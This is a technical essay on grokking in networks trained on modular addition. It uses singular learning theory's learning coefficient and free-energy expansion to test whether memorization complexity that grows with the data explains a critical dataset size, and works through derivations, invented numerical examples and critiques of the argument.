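# Memorization and generalization as competing phases: does complexity that grows with the data explain the critical dataset size for grokking?

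## Grokking and the learning coefficient

Grokking is a jump in a neural network's test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. For a long time, the network answers nearly every training example correctly but does barely better than chance on examples it has not seen. Then its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Researchers study grokking mostly on small arithmetic tables, because a network can fit part of such a table either by memorizing the answers one by one or by learning the rule that generates them.

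Which of these happens depends partly on the amount of data. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, suggests a reason. In this theory, each solution has a learning coefficient, which is higher when the weights have less room to vary around that solution. If the memorizing solution's coefficient grows with the number of training examples and the rule's does not, there should be a critical dataset size above which the rule has the advantage.

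### The task and the first experiments

The usual task is addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The inputs are pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, so the full table has 113² = 12,769 entries. An experimenter picks N of them at random for training and tests the network on the rest. At a training fraction of 30%, N is about 3,830, which leaves about 8,900 for testing.

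The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 60 comes before 61, so it can learn about the numbers only from the equations. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who first reported the effect in *Grokking*, compare the task to filling in a Sudoku.

Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. They used a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed before step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again, so anyone watching it would have had good reason to conclude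 that the model was overfitted and stop the run early.

Power and colleagues found that long delays before generalization were typical near the smallest dataset on which a network still generalized within their step budget. The delay grew quickly as the dataset shrank. On larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose roughly together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized the examples and never generalized within the budget at any training fraction up to 95%.

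Later work extended these 2022 results. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, and suggested that it may occur in any model where complexity and error together guide the search for a solution. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small networks and found that grokking disappeared when model size, dataset size or weight decay (a steady pull of every weight towards zero) was outside a certain range.

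### A lookup and a rule

A memorizing solution works as a lookup table. For each pair in the training set, the weights produce a high score for the stored answer. Other pairs have no stored answer, so accuracy on them is near chance (1 in 113). Pearce and colleagues showed the difference between memorizing and generalizing on a simpler problem, in which a network reads thirty binary digits and reports whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The network had large weights on all thirty digits while it was memorizing its 1,200 training sequences, but once it generalized, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost nothing.

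For modular addition the rule took more work to find. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the table for p = 113, with weight decay, and took the trained weights apart. Test accuracy in these networks rose after roughly 10,000 passes over the training set. What they found inside was trigonometry:

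1. The first layer places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. In practice it stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. The middle layers multiply sines and cosines of wa and wb to obtain the sine and cosine of w(a + b). On the circle, this adds the two angles.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a + b modulo 113.

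The wrap-around needs no separate step. For 60 + 70 and the candidate 17, the remaining angle is 113w, which is k full turns, so its cosine is 1.

One value of k would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.9985 (own calculation), a tiny margin. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely used five values, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the five scores. The five cosines all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59 (own calculation). A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way.

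The rule doesn't refer to particular training pairs, so it also covers unseen ones. A network can implement it with very few parameters. Pearce and colleagues gave a network the circle for p = 67 in advance and found that five neurons, with 20 trained parameters in total, added every pair correctly.

The jump in test accuracy was the last stage of a slower process. In the run that Nanda and colleagues followed, the network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 passes, then built up the trigonometric rule until about pass 9,400 while test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped after that, as the network shed the memorized part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives this account.

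### Measuring the room around a solution

Both solutions fit the training examples, so training loss alone hardly separates them. Singular learning theory separates them by volume. Take a solution w*, meaning a setting of all the weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it in the space of weights. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those settings inside the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

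V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

with a positive constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m ≥ 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Watanabe proved the law for the whole parameter space, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. The loss in their definition is the population loss, an average over the distribution from which the examples come and not over the N examples actually drawn.

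A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weight settings do almost as well. When m = 1, Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time the tolerance halves.

The simplest case is a quadratic bowl. With one weight and the loss w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε. With d weights and the loss w₁² + … + w_d², they form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10 if there is one weight and by a factor of ten billion if there are ten. A steeper bowl changes c but not λ.

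Now take two weights in series, a network that multiplies its input first by a and then by b, when the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to (ab)². The loss vanishes whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions fill both coordinate axes, and the region of low loss is a cross whose arms get thinner away from the centre. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area with (ab)² ≤ ε is exactly 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε) (own calculation). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the same example and states the consequence: λ stays at 1/2, where a two-dimensional bowl would have 1, and a logarithm appears, so m = 2. Here are the two areas side by side (own calculation):

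| Tolerance ε | Bowl, a² + b² | Cross, (ab)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.22 | about 710 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | about 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000000031 | 0.0041 | about 130,000 |

Counting curved directions fails at the centre of the cross. The loss has no curvature there in any direction, so the count would give the solution a dimension of zero, even though the loss changes nearby. The online explainer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* makes this point with a similar example and treats 2λ as the effective dimension instead (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ).

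Redundant parameters lower λ. Suppose that only r of the d directions in weight space change what the network computes, and that the loss is quadratic in those r. The other d − r directions each contribute a fixed length to the volume, whatever the tolerance ε, so only the lengths along the r directions shrink with ε. The volume then scales as ε^(r/2), and λ is r/2. Neural networks have many redundant directions. For instance, if a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

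*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example in which the learning coefficient λ rises by exactly 1/2 for each free parameter that becomes constrained. The network passes six inputs through two hidden units. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon, and another arranges all six as a hexagon. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon constrains three parameters that had been free, and λ rises from 7 to 8.5.

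Nobody can compute λ by hand for large networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the solution. λ depends on the network as well as on the function the network computes, so a lower λ does not always mean a simpler function in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model in which the identity function has λ = 1/2 and a random lookup table has λ = 1/16, which means that the loss stays low over a larger region around the lookup table. The claim that memorization has a higher λ than generalization in a real network therefore has to be shown, because it does not follow from the definition.

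### Free energy and posterior odds

To turn volume into a preference, the theory uses Bayes' rule. One starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over all weight settings, and multiplies it at each setting by the probability which that setting assigns to the training answers. The result, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior. If L(w) is the average training loss, measured as minus the log of the probability given to the correct answer, then the probability of all N answers together is exp(−N·L(w)). The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before rescaling:

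F = −log ∫ exp(−N·L(w)) φ(w) dw

with the integral running over the region. A lower F means more posterior weight. For a small ball around a solution w*, and as N goes to infinity, Lau and colleagues give the expansion

F = N·L(w*) + λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a remainder that stays bounded.

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data. Each example the solution fits poorly adds to this term, so it grows in proportion to N for any solution that still makes errors.

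The second term is a penalty for having only a small volume of settings around w* that fit the data almost as well as w* does. Roughly, a setting qualifies if its total loss over the N examples exceeds that of w* by less than about 1, which means its average loss is higher by less than about 1/N. These settings have volume V(1/N), which is roughly c · N^(−λ) · (log N)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log N − (m − 1) log log N − log c, which gives the remaining terms of the formula, with log c absorbed in the remainder.

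The usual approximation keeps only N·L + λ log N, which is harmless for very large N. At N = 3,830, log N is 8.25 and log log N is 2.1 (natural logarithms). For the cross, the second term is 4.1 and the third term subtracts half of that (own calculation). The third term makes little difference when λ is in the hundreds, but it is not always small at the sizes of these experiments.

Free energy is a logarithm, so small differences in it correspond to large differences in odds. If one region's free energy is lower by ΔF, the posterior odds in its favour are e^ΔF to 1. A difference of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 10 gives about 22,000 to 1. When two solutions have the same training loss and multiplicity but differ in λ by Δλ, the odds are N^Δλ to 1 in favour of the lower λ, ignoring the bounded remainder. In an invented example with N = 3,830, one solution has λ = 450 and the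 other λ = 440. Their λ log N terms are 3,713 and 3,630, which differ by only about 2%, but the odds are roughly 10³⁶ to 1 (own calculation). The odds are just as sensitive to the first term, N times the training loss. The two solutions would be equally likely if the one with the higher λ had a training loss lower by 0.022 per example.

Here, a phase is a region of parameter space that holds most of the posterior over some range of a control variable, in this case N. Nanda and colleagues also use the word for successive stages of one training run, but those are periods of time. In the pentagon and hexagon example, the pentagon has the lower λ and the higher loss, 0.0687 against 0.0482. With those losses in the formula and the terms after λ log N dropped, the pentagon has about 130 times the hexagon's posterior probability at N = 100, the two are equal near N = 450, and the hexagon has about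 27,000 times the pentagon's at N = 1,000 (own calculation). This change is a phase transition, and more data causes it because each new example adds to the pentagon's disadvantage in total loss.

All of this concerns the posterior. Levine stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover gradient descent, which trains real networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies the theory to modular addition and also separates sample size from training time, since a network groks while its dataset stays fixed. Free energy can at most identify which solution a given N favours. The loss term decides between the pentagon and the hexagon, but it is nearly the same for the memorizing solution and the rule on an arithmetic table, because both fit the training examples almost perfectly. Any preference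 between those two solutions has to come from λ log N.

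## The argument for a critical dataset size

When two solutions fit the training examples equally well and each has a constant learning coefficient, there is no critical dataset size. Odds of N^Δλ to 1 favour the lower λ for a training set of two examples just as they do for one of two thousand. More data makes the preference stronger but never reverses it. For a reversal, at least one of the coefficients has to change with N. The argument for a critical dataset size places that change in the memorizing solution. It has four premises:

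1. The memorizing solution and the generalizing solution fit the training data equally well.
2. Between solutions that fit equally well, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower λ.
3. The memorizing solution's coefficient grows in proportion to the training set, so that λ_mem ≈ c·N, where c is the cost of storing one example.
4. The generalizing solution's coefficient, λ_gen, stays the same whatever the size of the training set.

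A lookup table with ten entries constrains few parameters, and each additional entry constrains more. The rule constrains the same number of parameters for ten examples as for ten thousand. The table therefore has a lower λ than the rule on small training sets and a higher λ on large ones.

### The formula

In the free energy N·L + λ log N, the first term is the same for both solutions and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

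F_mem − F_gen ≈ (cN − λ_gen) log N = c(N − N*) log N, with N* = λ_gen / c.

N* is the critical dataset size. Below it the difference is negative and the memorizing solution has the lower free energy. Above it the rule does. If the rule has a λ of 1,000 and each stored example adds 1, the two are level at 1,000 examples. These numbers are invented, but they show how the odds behave around the threshold (own calculation):

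| N | λ_mem | λ_gen | F_mem − F_gen | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | 1,000 | −680 | 10²⁹⁵ to 1 for memorizing |
| 990 | 990 | 1,000 | −69 | 10³⁰ to 1 for memorizing |
| 999 | 999 | 1,000 | −6.9 | 999 to 1 for memorizing |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | even |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,001 to 1 for the rule |
| 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 69 | 10³⁰ to 1 for the rule |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 700 | 10³⁰⁴ to 1 for the rule |

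A small difference in fit changes the threshold only slightly. If the rule's training loss is 0.1 higher per example, meaning it assigns about 10% less probability to the correct answers, N* rises from 1,000 to about 1,015 (own calculation).

Cullen and colleagues also describe a sharp switch between competing solutions at a critical sample size. They give the free-energy gap between solutions of similar training loss as (λ_a − λ_b) log N, which never changes sign if the coefficients are constant. In the pentagon and hexagon example they cite, the switch comes from a difference in training loss. On an arithmetic table, the memorizing and generalizing solutions have almost the same training loss, so the argument for a critical dataset size depends almost entirely on the claim that λ_mem grows with N.

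Cullen and colleagues distinguish sample size from training time, and the same distinction applies to N*. A network that groks after 10,000 passes through its training data has not crossed N* at that moment, because the formula compares networks trained on different amounts of data.

### The cost of storing one example

The claim that λ_mem is proportional to N rests on an informal estimate that one memorized example takes up about one parameter. The interpretability researchers Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob call this a folklore idea in their 2023 online dialogue, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. They used it to explain why memorization is fast and were not discussing critical dataset sizes. If a network has to get only one weight right to store an example, a random search will find that weight quickly, so memorization starts early. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped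 valleys in the loss landscape* makes the related point that guessing twenty parameters at once is exponentially harder than guessing ten parameters twice. Memorization breaks up into many such small steps, which would explain why a network can memorize first even when the rule has the lower λ.

Counting constraints gives some support to the estimate. Suppose a model whose output is linear in its d weights is fitted by least squares to N examples, each with a single number as its answer. If the examples are independent and N is less than d, then N directions in weight space change the fit and the other d − N do not. The training loss is quadratic in those N directions, so λ = N/2 and c = 1/2 (own calculation). This agrees with the folklore because the effective dimension is 2λ, so each effective parameter adds 1/2 to λ.

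In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated λ for networks that had memorized random tables, and their estimates rose by closer to 1 per example. A reasonable working assumption is that c lies between 1/2 and 1, which leaves N* uncertain by a factor of two.

Modular addition complicates the count because the network produces p scores for every example. A squared-error loss requires all p scores to match their targets, so one example can impose up to p constraints, and c can be as high as p/2. Cross-entropy, the log-probability loss in the free-energy formula, requires less. Kaarel and Dmitry argue that when there are many possible answers, early training under this loss mostly raises the correct answer's score and leaves the others roughly unchanged. That amounts to one number per example, which is much closer to the folklore,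 although their derivation covers only early training.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported a related result in their online publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a different kind of network, a toy model that had to pass n input features through a small hidden layer. When the number of training examples T was much smaller than n, the networks arranged the examples, rather than the features, in regular geometric figures in that layer. Their explanation is that T examples are easier to represent than n features. This is the same trade-off as in the argument for N*, with T on the memorizing side and n on the generalizing side. The researchers describe their theory as naive and expect it to be too simple.

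Storing an example must also add less to the free energy than getting it wrong. A network that ignores its input and gives every answer the same probability has a loss of log p per example, or 4.7 for p = 113. Its own λ doesn't grow with N and can be small, since most of its weights are free to vary. By the formula above, storing an example adds c log N, which is 6.9 at N = 1,000 if c = 1. Guessing would then have the lower free energy, and the memorizing solution would have little posterior probability at that size. With c = 1/2, storing an example adds only 3.5, and this stays below log p until N reaches p², the full table (own calculation). So the argument works much better with c near 1/2 than with c near 1, at least if the approximate formula is accurate enough for this comparison.

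Cullen and colleagues derived coefficients for a specific case, and their results are awkward for the argument. They analysed a two-layer network with K hidden units that square their input, trained with squared error. In the lazy regime, the early part of training in which the hidden features barely change, they obtain

λ_mem = (p/2) · min(l, K),

where l is the number of independent directions that the random hidden features span on the data. Since l can't exceed the number of examples, λ_mem can rise by as much as p/2 per example while N is below K, but it can't rise further once it reaches pK/2. One of their experiments used p = 53 and K = 1,024. In a network of that size, growth could continue up to 1,024 examples at most, about 36% of the table (own calculation). For modular addition they give bounds on λ_mem that contain p and K but not N.

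Their generic value for the generalizing solution is λ_gen = K(3p − 1)/2. This is larger than pK/2 for every p and K, so on these two formulas the memorizing coefficient never reaches the generalizing one and there is no N* (own calculation). That is not enough to reject the argument, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and covers only the output weights, while the generalizing formula covers both layers. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a trained network may in effect use fewer distinct hidden units than it has, which lowers λ_gen in proportion. The network would have to use fewer than about K/3 distinct units for λ_gen to fall below pK/2 (own calculation).

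### The cost of the rule

The argument for a constant λ_gen is simpler. A network that computes cosines of w(a + b − c) already gives the right answer on the next training example, so fitting that example requires no added complexity. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) applies the same reasoning to parameter norm and also arrives at a critical dataset size. Kaarel and Dmitry also take the effective dimension of the generalizing solution to be much smaller than the number of examples in their experiments, which would put those experiments above N*.

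Constant here means independent of N, so λ_gen can still depend on p, the architecture and which version of the rule the network learns. If networks trained on more data learned a version with more frequencies, and the extra frequencies raised λ, then λ_gen would increase with N.

The remaining step is to determine which of the two solutions the posterior favors. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, calls this "internal model selection". The free energy of the whole network is approximately the lowest value of N·L + λ log N over all regions of its parameter space, so the comparison is between regions of one network. Lakkapragada also compared two different models on a sine-wave task, and reports in a footnote that a wide network that memorized had a lower λ than a linear model built from sines and cosines,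 because the wide network had so many redundant parameters. This is another case of memorizing with a low λ, but it isn't a counterexample, because the two models don't compete within one posterior.

A harder problem is that there may be no memorizing region in the required sense. The local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but Kaarel suggested in the dialogue that memorizing solutions may not sit in basins at all once the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Dmitry agreed that he was using "basin" loosely. He expects each memorized example to make a small dip in the loss, of order 1/N, but not necessarily a local minimum. If training only slows down near the memorizing solution before moving on to the rule, then λ_mem is at best a useful description of the loss near that solution, and the formula for N* is equally loose because it depends on λ_mem.

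### Predictions

If the argument is right, the threshold is a number of examples, and the fraction of the table has no importance of its own. For a single value of p the two descriptions can't be told apart, so a test has to vary p. Suppose that λ_gen is proportional to p and that λ_gen/c = 10p, where the 10 is invented. The threshold then comes at the following sizes (own calculation):

| p | Full table | N* | N* as a share of the table |
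|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,809 | 530 | 19% |
| 113 | 12,769 | 1,130 | 8.8% |
| 211 | 44,521 | 2,110 | 4.7% |

The critical fraction falls as 1/p. If the threshold were at the same fraction for every p, N* would grow as p², which would fit the argument only if λ_gen/c also grew as p². Only distinct examples count toward N*. Showing the network the same equation twice does not make the lookup table more complex, so duplicates should not favor the rule.

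For a given c, N* is proportional to λ_gen. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates of λ_gen were close to linear in p, so N* should also be roughly linear in p if c does not depend on p. With squared error, however, c may be as high as p/2. λ_gen and c could then both grow in proportion to p, and N* would be the same number of examples for every table. If λ_gen grows with the network's width K, as in Cullen and colleagues' generic formula, and c does not, wider networks need more data before the rule has the advantage.

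The posterior depends on the data, the architecture and the prior, not on the initial weights or the learning rate. N* should therefore be the same whether a network starts from random weights or has already learned the rule. Ungrokking is the loss of test accuracy when a network that has generalized is trained further on a smaller dataset. It should begin at the dataset size where grokking stops.

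Real training may not behave this way. Dmitry reports that in his experiments with Panickssery, networks were more likely to get stuck memorizing when trained with a low learning rate, or with plain gradient descent on small batches instead of Adam (a method that adapts the step size for each weight). Such a difference would mean that the posterior alone does not determine the threshold an experimenter sees, but it would not refute the claim about the posterior itself. A limited number of training steps has a similar effect, because just above N* the posterior may favour the rule even though the network needs more steps to learn it than the experiment allows.

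The switch should also be very sharp. Near the threshold, each additional example changes the log-odds by about c log N. With c = 1 and N = 1,000, this is 6.9 nats (natural-log units), so a single example multiplies the odds by about 1,000. The rule's share of the posterior goes from 1% to 99% within 1.3 examples, or within 2.7 if c = 1/2 (own calculation). For p = 113, 1% of the table is 128 examples, so an experiment that varies the training fraction in steps of 1% should find memorization at one size and the rule at the next.

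The sharpness of the transition can separate this argument from a rival that also predicts a threshold. Suppose that λ_mem is constant and exceeds λ_gen by 10, and that the bounded remainder in the free energy favours memorizing by 69. The two solutions again have equal free energy near N = 1,000, but the rule's share now rises from 1% to 99% between about 630 and about 1,580 examples (own calculation). A transition that wide would suggest that the threshold comes from differences between fixed constants rather than from a λ_mem that grows with every example.

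In the narrow band around N*, the prediction is about the proportion of networks that learn the rule. Each sample from the posterior is one solution or the other, so some networks should score near 100% on the test set and others near chance. Middling test accuracy in every network would not fit the prediction. Averages over many training sets are harder to interpret, because c may vary with the examples drawn. If c varies by 1%, N* moves by about 10 examples at this size, which is several times the width of the switch for any one training set (own calculation). The averaged curve will then look smoother than the individual curves.

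## Whether the free-energy formula holds when complexity depends on the data

The threshold N* = λ_gen/c comes from substituting λ_mem = cN into the expansion N·L + λ log N. Watanabe's theorem does not cover that step, because it concerns a fixed loss function with a fixed λ as N goes to infinity. In that setting, the omitted terms grow no faster than log log N. If λ grows with N, they can grow much faster, perhaps as fast as the terms in the formula.

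### Population loss and training loss

λ is defined by the population loss, not the training loss. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that the training loss is random because it depends on which examples were sampled, and that averaging over samples removes this randomness. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also treats λ as a property of the population loss. For modular addition, the population is the full table of p² entries, so λ depends on p, the network and the weights w*, but its definition does not include N. N affects the free energy only through the factor log N and the fit.

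A memorizing solution is not a minimum of the population loss. Suppose a network has memorized 30% of the table for p = 113 and spreads its probability evenly over the answers on the other 70%. Its population loss is about 3.3 nats per entry (own calculation), and would be much higher if it gave confident wrong answers. A small weight change that makes the right answers more likely on some unseen entries lowers this loss, so the loss has a nonzero slope at the memorizing solution. Lau and colleagues define λ only where no setting in a ball around w* has a lower loss than w*. Where the loss slopes, about half of any small ball around w* has a lower loss than w*. The volume V(ε) therefore does not shrink to zero with the tolerance ε, and there is no exponent to measure.

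The theory's preference for low λ has the same restriction. As Levine states it, the preference holds among parameters that all fit the truth exactly, so it doesn't cover a memorizing solution, which fits only the sample.

The limit N → ∞ is also a problem. The theory assumes independent draws, and for p = 113 it takes about 128,000 of them, on average, to see every entry in the table (own calculation). Once the training set contains the whole table, a lookup that fits it is correct on every entry. The memorizing and generalizing solutions therefore differ only while the training set contains fewer than p² distinct entries, and a theorem about infinite N gives no guarantee there.

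### Fixing the examples

One can repair the argument by treating the N fixed training examples as the whole population and defining the loss as the average over them. If both solutions fit the examples exactly, both are minima of this loss. The volume law still applies because it holds for any non-negative analytic function, regardless of the data used to define it. The resulting λ is specific to the training set and may grow with N.

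With N fixed, something else has to go to infinity. Cullen and colleagues, who also work with fixed-data losses, write the expansion with an inverse temperature β, a number that multiplies the loss in the posterior. Setting β = 2 has the same effect as counting every example twice. As β grows, the free energy of a region becomes

F = βN·L(w*) + λ log(βN) − (m − 1) log log(βN) + a remainder that stays bounded for that dataset.

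Ordinary Bayesian learning has β = 1. The expansion holds for each dataset separately, but the remainder can differ between datasets, and nothing prevents it from growing with N.

Treating the training set as the population makes one of the theory's conditions easier to meet. Lau and colleagues assume that all the best weight settings make the same predictions almost everywhere. The memorizing solution and the rule disagree on unseen entries, but those entries now have zero probability.

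In their proof for the lazy regime, Cullen and colleagues fit the output weights to the training examples but average over all p² entries. The rank they obtain is therefore the rank of the full table, which is why their bounds on λ_mem contain no N.

The repair has two drawbacks. First, λ_mem can't grow indefinitely. Near a smooth minimum in the interior of weight space, the excess loss is at most some constant C times the squared distance from the minimum. A ball of radius √(ε/C) therefore lies within the tolerance, so V(ε) is at least proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ is at most d/2 for a network with d weights (own calculation). This limit can matter in practice. The transformer of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 weights. With squared error on all 97 scores, each example could add up to 97/2 to λ, which could then reach its ceiling at about 4,100 examples, or 44% of the table (own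 calculation). With one constraint per example, even the full table would leave λ far below the ceiling.

The second problem is with cross-entropy. A network that classifies every training example correctly can always reduce this loss by scaling up its scores, so no finite weights minimize it. With a single weight w and the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), the loss is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows. The theory requires w to lie in a bounded interval, which puts the minimum at the upper end, where the loss is still decreasing. The coefficient there is 1, which exceeds the ceiling of 1/2 for one weight (own calculation).

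With weight decay, the loss plus the penalty has a finite minimum, but the training loss there is above zero. In Smith and Le's (2017) *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, for example, the training cross-entropy of a logistic regression vanished only under weak regularization. Squared loss avoids this problem, so the next two calculations use it.

### Counting the directions that change the fit

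For a network with d weights that produces one number per example and fits N examples exactly, the Jacobian is the N × d matrix of derivatives of the N outputs with respect to the weights. Its rank r is the number of independent rows, and also the number of independent directions in weight space that change any training output.

Suppose that r is the same for all weight settings close to the solution. By the constant rank theorem, the weights then have new coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which the training outputs depend only on the first r. The loss lies between two constant multiples of u₁² + … + u_r², so the volume scales as ε^(r/2). Hence λ = r/2, with multiplicity 1 (own calculation). Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights, such as this one. Cullen and colleagues obtained r/2 for networks linearized around their initial weights, and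 this calculation extends their result to nonlinear networks wherever the rank is constant. The formula can fail where the rank changes. For the two-weight product ab, the Jacobian has rank 0 at the centre of the cross and rank 1 nearby, and λ at the centre is 1/2 rather than 0.

At a generic memorizing solution, each new example adds a row that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. The rank therefore rises by one per example until no independent directions are left, which happens at d or a little below because some directions never change the output. Until then, λ_mem = N/2, which agrees with the count for linear models and gives c = 1/2.

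The same count applies to the rule. Let R be the rank of its Jacobian over the full table. Training examples generically add independent rows until N reaches R, so λ_gen also equals N/2 up to that point. Further rows are combinations of earlier ones, so λ_gen stays at R/2. For example, suppose a network has 10,000 weights and R = 1,000. Both solutions have λ = 250 at 500 examples and λ = 500 at 1,000 examples. At 5,000 examples, the memorizing solution has λ = 2,500, while the rule still has λ = 500 (own calculation).

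The learning coefficient favours the rule above the threshold R = λ_gen/c, as predicted. Below the threshold the two solutions tie, although the argument led us to expect memorizing to be favoured. That expectation was wrong because it relied on the rule constraining as many parameters with ten examples as with ten thousand. Ten examples constrain only ten directions. Starting from weights that implement the rule, one can move in all the other directions without spoiling the fit, and many of those moves destroy the rule. On a small training set, the region around the rule therefore consists largely of weights that fit the examples but fail on other inputs.

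Even above R, the rule has an advantage only if it uses fewer independent directions than the network has. The generic λ_gen of Cullen and colleagues is the maximum their architecture allows, so a rule with that λ_gen would tie with a generic memorizing solution at every N.

A preference for memorizing on small datasets must therefore come from terms the formula leaves out, such as the amount of prior weight near each kind of solution.

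### A model with an exact answer

A small Gaussian model shows how large those terms can be. Suppose N examples fall evenly into k = 100 groups, and all examples in a group share one correct value. A lookup table ignores the groups and gives each example its own weight. The shared rule has one weight per group, but it works only if the network already assigns the examples to the right groups. Let B be the penalty for selecting the rule, defined as minus the log of the prior probability that the network has the right grouping. Each weight has a Gaussian prior whose variance is 100 times that of the noise in the observed values.

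Learning a weight from one example reduces its variance by a factor of 101, which costs ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats. A weight that has seen N/k examples has its variance reduced by a factor of 1 + 100N/k. The total costs are

lookup table: (N/2) ln 101

shared rule: B + (k/2) ln(1 + 100N/k).

Smith and Le call these terms the Occam factor. They equal half the sum, over the weights, of the log of the ratio of the curvature to the regularization constant. Lau and colleagues object that this approximation breaks down in neural networks, where many curvatures are zero, and is valid only for a very benign kind of degeneracy. This problem does not arise in a Gaussian model.

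With B = 500, an invented figure that corresponds to one part in 10²¹⁷ of the prior, the costs in nats are as follows (own calculation):

| N | Lookup table | Shared rule | λ log N for the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 231 | 731 | 230 |
| 200 | 462 | 765 | 530 |
| 343 | 791 | 792 | 1,001 |
| 500 | 1,154 | 811 | 1,554 |
| 1,000 | 2,308 | 845 | 3,454 |

The free energies of the two solutions cross near N = 343. At N = 100 there is one example per group, so both solutions learn the same number of weights and their free energies differ by exactly B. In this model, the preference for memorizing on small datasets comes entirely from B.

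The learning coefficient is N/2 for the lookup table and k/2 = 50 for the rule. Comparing only these coefficients gives a predicted crossing of N* = 50/(1/2) = 100, less than a third of the true value. Doubling B to 1,000 moves the true crossing to about 571 but leaves N* at 100 (own calculation).

The last column of the table shows a second error. The lookup table's complexity penalty grows in proportion to N, but the formula has it growing as N log N. The log N in λ log N comes from weights becoming more precise as data accumulates. This happens in the shared rule, where each weight is fit to N/k examples, but not in the lookup table, where each weight is fit to one example however large the training set is.

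The inverse temperature makes it possible to see where the log N goes. The lookup table's cost at inverse temperature β is (N/2) ln(1 + 100β), which for large β is close to

(N/2) log(βN) + (N/2) log(100/N).

The first term is λ log(βN), as the theory predicts. The second term, the remainder, is constant for a fixed dataset but changes with N. At β = 1, the log N parts of the two terms cancel (own calculation).

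Measuring λ correctly would not expose the error. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient from how much the average loss rises when one samples weights near the solution at β = 1/log N. For this lookup table at N = 1,000, with a Gaussian of the same width centred on the solution, their method would give about 468, close to the true value of 500 (own calculation). Multiplying 500 by log N still overstates the complexity term by half. The estimator measures how the free energy changes with temperature on one dataset, but the argument for N* depends on how it changes as the dataset grows. Lau and colleagues mention a related quantity, the learning capacity, as a finite-sample version of the coefficient that can vary with N. Its inventors found that it levels off at very small and very large N, with a sharp transition in between.

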